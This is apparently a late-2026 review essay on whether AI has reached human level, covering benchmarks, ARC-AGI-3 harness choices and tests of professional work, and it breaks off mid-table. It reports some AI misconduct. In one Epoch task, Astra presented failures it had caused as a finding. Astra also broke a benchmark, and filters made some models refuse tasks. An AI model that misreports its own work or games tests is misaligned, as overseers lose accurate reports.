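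On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis. He had developed the proof with Anthropic's Claude models, and it lowers the exponent from 7/8 to about 1/2. For primes below 10^16, ignoring smaller factors, the October result allows an error of around 100 trillion, and the November result around 100 million.

Alpöge published no readable paper, only 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every logical step. The people who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

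- Experts had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The first check is needed because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI released separate Lean proofs that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different. Whether they differ is an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP question. According to Anthropic's paper, as quoted in VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), the match between its formal and informal statements "was judged only by AI readers".

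The Riemann proof is evidence of what a strong mathematician and an AI can do together. Alpöge and Claude collaborated for about six weeks, according to VentureBeat, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge's remark that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The October results are better evidence about AI alone, since most of them came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). There is also one fairly direct comparison with a human expert. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and OpenAI then used Astra to help bring it down to 186.

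*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the broadest count, ranking open math problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four. Most of the AI results were not counterexamples, which can sometimes be found just by searching. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

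Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks we will remember the proof as the moment we realised AI had overtaken people in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede disagree. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that the AI's proof is not. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard makes the point more mildly: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". It is reasonable to want to understand a proof, but a lack of understanding doesn't show that AI failed to find one. Anyone whose theorem assumed the Riemann hypothesis can now drop the assumption, whether or not they can follow the argument. Human authorship doesn't guarantee a sound proof either. A 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the day of Alpöge's announcement, and Torres notes that readers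 using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports a version of the Riemann proof that is 99.6% shorter, at 76,000 lines. It is still far too long for most people to read, and people have barely started turning it into ideas that other mathematicians can use.

### Science questions and research

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Some of that rise is because Fable 5.2 could use tools and the 2025 models couldn't, but tools alone aren't enough to answer questions this obscure.

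No single person could come near 74%, because hardly anyone knows both advanced chemistry and the grammar of ancient languages. The specialists who wrote the questions, working together, could answer nearly all of them. The score is therefore above the level of any one expert but below that of a group with the relevant expert for each question. GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, allows a cleaner comparison. Rein and colleagues, who published the wider GPQA set in 2023, found that people who had or were working towards doctorates in the relevant field answered 65% of its questions correctly. OpenAI reports 96.0% for Astra on the Diamond subset. AI clearly does better here, even allowing for the different question sets.

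Research is harder to score than exam questions, and AI's results on it are less even. On Terminal-Bench Science, Astra scored 64.6%, against 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On LifeSciBench the gap was much smaller, at 60.3% against 59.9%, and on GeneBench Pro Astra scored only 37.1%.

In November two physicists published work they had done with Astra. Nathaniel Craig, a visiting scientist at OpenAI, supplied a strategy for defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points, and Astra led the detailed proof. Craig calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, of Stanford and OpenAI, used Astra to develop a proposed quantum theory of gravity, which other physicists are contesting. Lean can check whether the mathematics of such a theory follows from its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions describe the universe. People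 also chose both problems. An AI that does the hard middle part of a project has matched scientists at some of their work, often the slowest part, but it hasn't shown that it can run a research programme.

### Coding benchmarks

In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 led the Coding Agent Index with a score of 70 in Anthropic's harness, and Astra scored 67 in OpenAI's Codex harness. This doesn't quite support OpenAI's claim that Astra is "the best model for software engineering to date". OpenAI's table includes the index but leaves Fable 5.1's entry blank. Astra's advantage was price, as it matched the older Fable 5 at less than half the cost per task.

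OpenAI's tables include no scores for human programmers, so any comparison with people is loose. Astra completed 57.9% of Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 63.9% of an internal set of database migrations, up from 37.3% and 42.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A professional who could complete only about three in five migrations wouldn't be considered very good, though no programmer could complete them nearly as fast as Astra.

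Security work is where AI comes closest to the top human experts. Outside specialists tested Astra without its usual safeguards and found that it could use previously unknown flaws to run code of its choice inside hardened browsers, which very few people can do. Astra was still far from reliable at turning known flaws into working attacks. It succeeded on 42.4% of the tasks in ExploitGym and on 39.0% of a set built from flaws at most about three months old.

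### Computer use

Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well an agent operates a computer directly. The score includes credit for partly finished tasks, so the share Astra completed may be lower, and it covers only tasks that don't need the internet. The published table has no human baseline. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

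A video game provides the human comparison that OSWorld 2.0 lacks. Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, tests models on Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards. The model has to click on the right things and plan across a long run without help. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give these shares of runs won:

| Game and setting | Astra | Top human players (estimated) |
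|---|---|---|
| Original, base difficulty | 98% | – |
| Original, hardest difficulty | 17% | 85% |
| Sequel, hardest difficulty | 35% | 95% |

GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than Astra at the original's hardest setting, with 20%. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win at all. The models also played the sequel reasonably well, even though it came out only this year and their training data contained much less about it. They are still far behind the best players, but I don't expect the gap to last if they keep improving at this rate.

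### Language and conversation

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen ran Turing's Imitation Game with judges who chatted by text with a person and a machine for five minutes. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular human persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, far more often than they picked the real person. Later models have had no trouble with ordinary conversation either. The test is an easy one, however, because five minutes of small talk doesn't require a model to be right or to remember last month's conversation.

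Mowshowitz, who reads and uses these systems every week, says that AIs remain "remarkably bad" at good writing. That is one reader's judgement, and no software can test it the way Lean checks a proof. This may also partly explain why AIs do better at mathematics and programming than at writing, because reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and a computer can score a proof or a program far more reliably than an essay.

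### Visual perception

Astra finds the right button in screenshots of complicated professional software 92.7% of the time on ScreenSpot-Pro, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It improved even more at reading sheet music. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 0.84 at transcribing printed string quartets, where 1 is perfect, while its predecessor scored 0.19. That is better than most adults, who can't read a string quartet at all, but a trained musician would probably find a transcription that scored 0.84 rather sloppy.

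AI models still have trouble with simple pictures. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), a set of questions that people find easy, Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the models' wrong answers to visual perception. A system that can transcribe Haydn but miscounts the objects in a drawing has a jagged profile, meaning its abilities are far above human level in some areas and far below it in others.

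### Learning over weeks

Sceptics often say that AI can't learn from experience the way a new employee does. An employee who makes a mistake on Monday can usually avoid it on Friday, and after three months knows which customers need a phone call. The most recent comparison with a well-educated adult supports the sceptics, since GPT-5 scored 0 out of 10 for storing new long-term memories, but it dates from 2025.

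Models have since become much better at using long texts they are given. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model must retrieve a particular one of eight similar requests hidden in a very long conversation. For conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens (word fragments), Astra scored 96.3%, against 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement and the notes Astra can now keep in Codex make it much less likely to lose track of a long project.

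Neither of these is quite learning, though. Notes can record that a customer prefers the phone, but using the model doesn't change it, so it doesn't build up skill through practice the way a person does. Perhaps good enough notes would make the difference unimportant. A fair test would be to have a model play a hundred runs of Slay the Spire, with no limits on the notes it keeps, and see whether it wins more often by the end, as human players do.

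### Physical work

OpenAI lists results for Astra on about 40 tests, none of which involves moving an object. The closest to physical work is BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, on which Astra scored 95.9%.

Robots have made some progress outside the laboratory. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.5 model could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in. This is a good test, because a robot that had only memorised its movements would fail in an unfamiliar kitchen. But the company scored the robots on how much of each job they finished and didn't compare them with a human cleaner. The results are also too old to show how good robots are at the end of 2026.

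Weak robots may count against AGI under OpenAI's charter, but not under the definitions that leave out physical skills.

### Putting the benchmarks on one scale

Comparing models across all these tests is awkward, because they rarely take the same ones and 60% on a hard test can be worth more than 90% on an easy one. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) merges many benchmarks into a single scale. The method resembles the way that exam boards compare students who sat different papers. In its original form, it assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this curve:

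score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise as capability increases. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If a is 0.2, it scores 73% when its capability is 5 points above the difficulty and 88% when it is 10 points above. Epoch fits C, D and a to all the published scores at once, so two models can be compared even if they share few tests. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

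In its 11 November newsletter, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this one release added roughly four months' progress. A week later, GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it. The scale includes no human scores, so 174 doesn't mean "above human level". Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

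Epoch also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, where Fable 5.1 had 167. These scores can't be compared with November's 174 because Epoch has since revised its figures. Astra's overall score, for example, was 166 in Lee's article and 169 by October. The six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software scores is also much smaller than the contrast between solving famous open problems and losing four out of five hard runs of a card game. The index measures models against one another, so it doesn't show weaknesses they all share.

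Its rankings also depend on the choice of tests. Lee's overall scores put Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averages a different set of tests, put Astra five points behind Fable 5.1 and no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

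## What does a human-level benchmark score show?

A benchmark score measures how one system did on one set of tasks under one set of conditions. To call the score human level, you also need to know which people took the test and how they took it. ARC-AGI-3 is a good example because ARC Prize has published a lot about how it built the games, tested people and ran the models. ARC Prize also gave GPT-6 Astra two valid but very different scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

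### How ARC-AGI-3 works

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes 135 turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. ARC Prize doesn't tell people or models what the controls do or what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes one game in which the player has to discover that one key turns a container, another dips it in paint, and the goal is to copy a pattern in the corner. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge is little help.

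To check that people could do this, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public in San Francisco to try 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. It published 25 of the final games and held back the other 110, half of them for testing commercial models.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level an AI finishes, the formula is

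level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

"Human actions" is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished that level. If the median is 10, an AI that takes 20 actions scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%, so blind trial and error scores almost nothing. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third. An AI that takes fewer actions than the median can score up to 115% on a level, which can offset a slow level but not an unfinished one.

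### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists three companies' models above 97%.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
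| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | OpenAI's features |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% | Not stated |

The same list gives Astra only its higher score, so the November figures probably also come from harnesses that use each developer's own features.

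Smaller models are still far behind on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of still puzzles, but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Its harness may explain some of the gap. Even so, anyone who treated the first score as a measure of general reasoning would have greatly overestimated the second.

### Why Astra has two scores

Before each move, Astra generates reasoning that OpenAI keeps hidden. The standard harness discards this reasoning after the move, so Astra carries forward only any notes it includes in its reply. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets long.

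The standard score therefore shows how Astra compares with other models when all of them get the same bare interface. The adapter score shows how well Astra plays with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it. ARC Prize ran both at several settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
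| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra beat its best standard score by 34 points. Keeping its earlier work evidently helped much more than extra reasoning about each move. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so small differences, such as the one between 98.6% and 99.9%, may be due to chance.

Many reports, including one by The Next Web (TNW), compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard harness. TNW corrected the comparison in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With both models in the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a large gain. The correction's headline overstates the harness's role, because Astra needed both a better model and a better memory to reach 99.9%. OpenAI had already tried similar memory settings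 on GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 38.3% on the public games.

### Does human level belong to the model or the whole system?

The human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. They would have played much worse if they'd had only a few notes to go on instead. The adapter is therefore closer to the testers' conditions than the standard harness is.

Other additions give the AI tools that the human testers lacked. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' movements. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratchpad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

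A harness can also contain its designer's understanding of the test. Researchers at Duke University built one while looking at a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on a third game the model scored 0% with or without it. As an extreme example, ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an outside team's harness, Tycho, at 100% on the public games in July, more than a month before Astra's release.

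François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, has proposed a sensible rule for which test setups to allow. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The adapter qualifies because it uses documented features that any developer can switch on.

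Human level is therefore best understood as a property of the whole system, including its memory and tools. "Astra with its reasoning retained matched the median successful player" is more informative than "Astra is at human level" because it can be checked and it names the setting that changed the score by 37 points. The standard score still matters to anyone who plans to use Astra in software that doesn't keep its reasoning.

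### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that a top score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard after Astra succeeded. Its main reason is that the games are small and closed, with fixed rules and definite goals. Mike Knoop, the other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

Benchmark results may not carry over to open-ended work. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, contrasts Astra's result with an experiment that gave AI agents six days and $3,000 each to do their own research. The agents reviewed the literature, wrote code and produced papers, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and reviewers rejected the papers.

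Chollet also described a broader test in December 2024, under which AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) applied this test in *ARC Prize 2025* and concluded that AGI had not arrived. One set of such tasks is enough to support that conclusion. In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) provided a set of 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. That was two months before Astra, and the gap may have narrowed since.

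### How a high score can mislead

A model may score well because it has trained on similar material. ARC Prize kept the official tasks for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 private so that no model could memorise the answers. But a developer can use a model to generate and solve thousands of similar puzzles, then train on the solutions. While working on one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the number 3 with green and the number 6 with magenta. This is ARC's colour code, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. Chollet and colleagues took it as a sign that models had seen a lot of ARC material, but they couldn't tell whether Google had included that material on purpose or how much it had helped.

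ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones, which makes this kind of practice less useful but doesn't rule it out. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the hidden games to the developer's servers. It requires developers not to keep the data, but accepts that some may leak over time. Three companies passed 97% within about ten weeks, which could reflect general progress, a lot of practice on lookalike games, or both.

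Benchmark makers also prefer tasks that a computer can grade, because grading thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive. Reinforcement learning also works better on these tasks, so AI tends to improve fastest on the work that is easiest to test. Chollet and colleagues argue that today's models can reliably automate a field if their training covered it well and the field gives clear feedback on success. A puzzle game gives that feedback after every level, but a manager deciding whether to close a branch may not get it for years.

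The human score can be the weakest part of the comparison. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3, which means only that at least two people finished each game. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the results for the 25 public games add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%. In one game, only 2 of 14 people succeeded. Some people who failed may have lost interest, since the median failed attempt lasted about six minutes and success paid only an extra $5.

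OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48%, so 100% is a much higher standard than average human performance. A critic writing as momom2 accused ARC Prize of designing its measure to guarantee high human scores. The accusation of intent is unsupported, but the complaint about the baseline is largely right, because the median leaves out everyone who failed the level. Astra's standard score of 62.7% may already be higher than the average tester's, though that score and OpenAI's estimate come from different sets of games.

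Many benchmarks have much less human data. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, takes its human score of 83.7% from nine people. Its website compared this with 81.9% for a Claude Fable model, but the difference is meaningless with so few people, and the website has since crossed the comparison out. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions, reasonably demands that researchers establish human ability separately from model failures.

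The questions themselves can be faulty. In at least one level of ARC-AGI-3, an unlucky early choice made it impossible to finish in the fewest moves. Luck could therefore decide the score when ARC Prize used the second-best human as its baseline, which was one reason it switched to the median. Astra also found an unexpected way to break Epoch AI's board-game benchmark. Stewart (2026) reports in Epoch's newsletter of 8 October that Epoch now audits AI benchmarks and labels some flawed.

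Finally, a company can choose which run to publish. After the Astra launch, Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement and found five changed results. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for when a company repeats a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should say what they changed. Such disclosure would make it easier to notice when a company picks its best run, though it wouldn't prevent the practice.

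### How a low score can mislead

After the first poor results, ARC Prize studied 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and concluded that the models weren't learning the games. In the paint game, Opus had identified by its sixth move which actions turned and dipped the container, but it never combined them into a plan. Sometimes a model finished a level without understanding why, then carried its misunderstanding into the next one.

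OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offered another explanation in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A model that loses its record of why a move worked will look unable to learn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

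OpenAI wanted a higher score, but Chollet accepted that such settings were fair, and ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed the same effect. Besides forgetting, the earlier models kept mistaking new games for old ones such as Tetris and Breakout. Even with its memory restored, Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

Low scores can also result from how a benchmark's makers choose its questions. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam rejected any question that a leading AI could answer at the time (University of Sydney, 2026), so the first scores were bound to be low. Those scores were weak evidence of how often the models would fail an ordinary expert's questions.

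### The best a system can do and what it does reliably

Very different systems can have the same accuracy score. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) proposes asking each question in several wordings. A model's knowledge of an answer is reliable if the model answers correctly every time, brittle if it does so only sometimes, and absent if it never does. One model with 80% accuracy might know 80% of the answers reliably and the rest not at all, while another might get every question right in four wordings out of five. The first is more useful if you can find out which questions it gets wrong.

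In November, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to questions that people find easy. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants. The models answer without tools or a special harness, so the results reflect the models' own abilities.

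The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, and they got every question right at least once in four tries. Kelly and colleagues then set a stricter standard, under which a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on all four tries. The five best models passed 86% of families on average. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader with 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models passed less than a fifth of families.

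Some of this drop is simple arithmetic, since passing a family takes 16 correct answers in a row. If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would pass

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%

of families. The leading models did much better than that, so their mistakes must cluster in certain families, while they get most of the others right every time. Most of the wrong answers were on visual questions, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. Thinking for longer doesn't help much if the model has misread the picture.

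These results probably exaggerate how often models fail at easy things in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in the year had got it wrong, and they looked for failures that would seem absurd. People make slips too, so it would be fairer to compare the models with how often a person gets all 16 answers right, not with a perfect score.

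Whether an AI's best performance or its reliable performance matters more depends on what happens to its mistakes. A mathematician with a proof checker can let an AI fail many times and keep the one proof that works, so its best performance matters more. An agent that buys supplies by reading a screen and clicking has no such checker, so reliability matters more. If it misreads a quantity, the order may go out before anyone notices.

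## Can AI finish professional work to the standard an employer would accept?

AI usually cannot finish complete projects to the standard an employer would accept. Epoch AI gave leading models some of its own work in October 2026 and would have rejected or revised everything they produced. In a July test on freelance projects, the best agent met a paying client's standard about one time in six. AI does much better on office tasks of an hour or two when somebody has already collected the files, and the best models succeed at these about three times in four.

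### Work at Epoch AI

In February, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, tried to automate his own job with AI. The AI failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. Epoch has since expanded the exercise into the Epoch Automation Reports, which test AI on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly. Mantell and Stewart report that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October round, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

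Epoch grades AI's work on each task against a rubric of the points on which it would judge an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. Epoch would be happy to leave a task to AI only if the AI met 100% of them.

The items an AI meets may be the easy ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean it has done 65% of the work. In one task, Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set the token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce, so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A manager who read only the write-up would have been misled, because the only way to catch the mistake was to check how Astra had set up the experiment.

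The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. For instance, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The result was too cluttered to read easily, whereas Epoch's own designer produced a clean, simple chart.

AI met the standard on one task, making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable one on its first try, so Epoch dropped the task from the test and now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is good evidence that AI can do a small piece of a real job. But the test's average will understate progress if Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered.

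None of the six models that Hong tested in November met the employee standard either. Eleven tasks from one research group can't represent a whole profession, let alone all professions, but this is the most direct test of whether an employer would accept the work, because the employer set the pass mark.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work. Its 240 projects, most of them collected from freelancers on Upwork, include architecture, product design, animation, game development and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and a few took over 100. The median price was $200.

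For each project, the AI gets the written brief and the input files, and has to deliver finished work. Trained human evaluators then compare it with what the freelancer delivered and choose one of three grades:

1. The AI's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well, and a reasonable client would accept it.
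3. It also exceeds the freelancer's work in overall quality.

The automation rate is the percentage of projects rated 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. Their evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July update from the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, gives these results:

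| Date | AI | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Between the two rounds | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

The best score rose more than sixfold in under a year, partly because of a better harness. In July, the harness included a second agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, took screenshots, checked them against the brief and sent the work back for changes until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5's lead over the other models may be partly due to its larger budget, which was up to $150 per project compared with $50 for the others.

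US export controls interrupted the evaluation of Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects. Its score corresponds to 35 successes, so even if it had failed the remaining 22 projects, its rate would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of the others.

The index also measures "autoflation", the percentage fall in the total cost of the projects if the client uses an acceptable AI version whenever it is cheaper. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an AI can do only the first acceptably, for $10. The automation rate is 33%, but the total cost falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9%. A real client would save less, because they would also have to pay someone to check which of the three deliveries was acceptable.

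The index may somewhat understate what AI can do. The freelancer's own work passes by definition, so the score doesn't show how often a second freelancer would have matched it. The AI also gets no feedback from the client, though a real client might accept a flawed first version once it was corrected. On the other hand, Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require dealing with people, which might also be difficult for AI.

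The July results predate Astra and Fable 5.2. *DAYJOB* (2026), an October paper that introduces a test of healthcare and finance work, still gives an older figure, 2.5%, as the best result on the index.

### Office tasks with the files supplied

*GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, appeared in the same month as the Remote Labor Index but produced very different results. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their usual work into tasks. These cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. The best models of 2025 were approaching the experts in the quality of their work, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed one project in 40.

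Both results can be right. GDPval has 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public, and expert graders considered 89% of the public ones well specified, according to *DAYJOB*. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering activities that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better with more context. In an office, somebody has to gather that context and write clear instructions, which can be a large part of the job.

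Astra has no published GDPval score, so the claim that AI is close to expert quality on these tasks still depends on results from 2025 models, though current models have probably passed that level.

*APEX-Agents* (2026) tests AI agents on work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals in these fields created 33 simulated workplaces, each with its own files and software, and wrote 480 tasks to be done in them. They estimated that an experienced colleague would need one to two hours for each task. The score is the share of tasks that an agent gets right on a single attempt.

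Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the leaderboard of the company behind the test, had these results for an updated version in September:

| Model | Tasks passed | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% | ±4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5% | ±4.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | ±4.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.8% | ±5.1 |

The margins of error are too wide to show which of the first two is better. On Mercor's separate accounting test, Opus 5.5 came first with 61.8% and Astra scored 57.9%.

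A junior banker who got a quarter of such tasks wrong would need close supervision, but this is the most encouraging result for AI in professional work. It may overstate AI's ability, because Mercor has published the tasks and developers can train on them or on similar ones. Mercor has also written new questions for some older public benchmarks. GPT-6 Sol scored 89.4% on the original BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and 63.2% on Mercor's version. The new questions may be harder, but familiarity with the original ones could also explain some of the drop.

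### Two tests with much lower scores

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) tests AI agents on more than 1,000 tasks in 55 fields. Its makers developed the tasks with over 250 industry experts, using the US government's list of occupations as a guide and leaving out physical industries. An agent gets a full pass only if it does everything the task requires. In June, the average full pass rate on the hardest tier was below 1%.

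That figure is an average over many combinations of model and harness, so the best combination must have done better. The figure also covers only the hardest tier. OpenAI has since said that Astra set a new record on the exam, so the June figure is probably out of date.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, worked with 14 specialised partners to write GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and materials science. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in late November with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. The best model from any other company, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%.

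GDPx counts a refusal as a failure, and safety filters sometimes stop the leading models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. A refusal is no use to an employer, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks the skill. Kan and colleagues also publish a version of the ranking that leaves out these three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance, where the main ranking gives full marks or nothing.

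SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects the strongest models to matter most, and left out others, such as government and real estate. It presents the low scores as an advantage because they leave room to distinguish future models. A score of 19.3% is therefore not an estimate of how much professional work AI can do.

### Why the scores are so far apart

| Test | Work | What the score counts | Leading result |
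|---|---|---|---|
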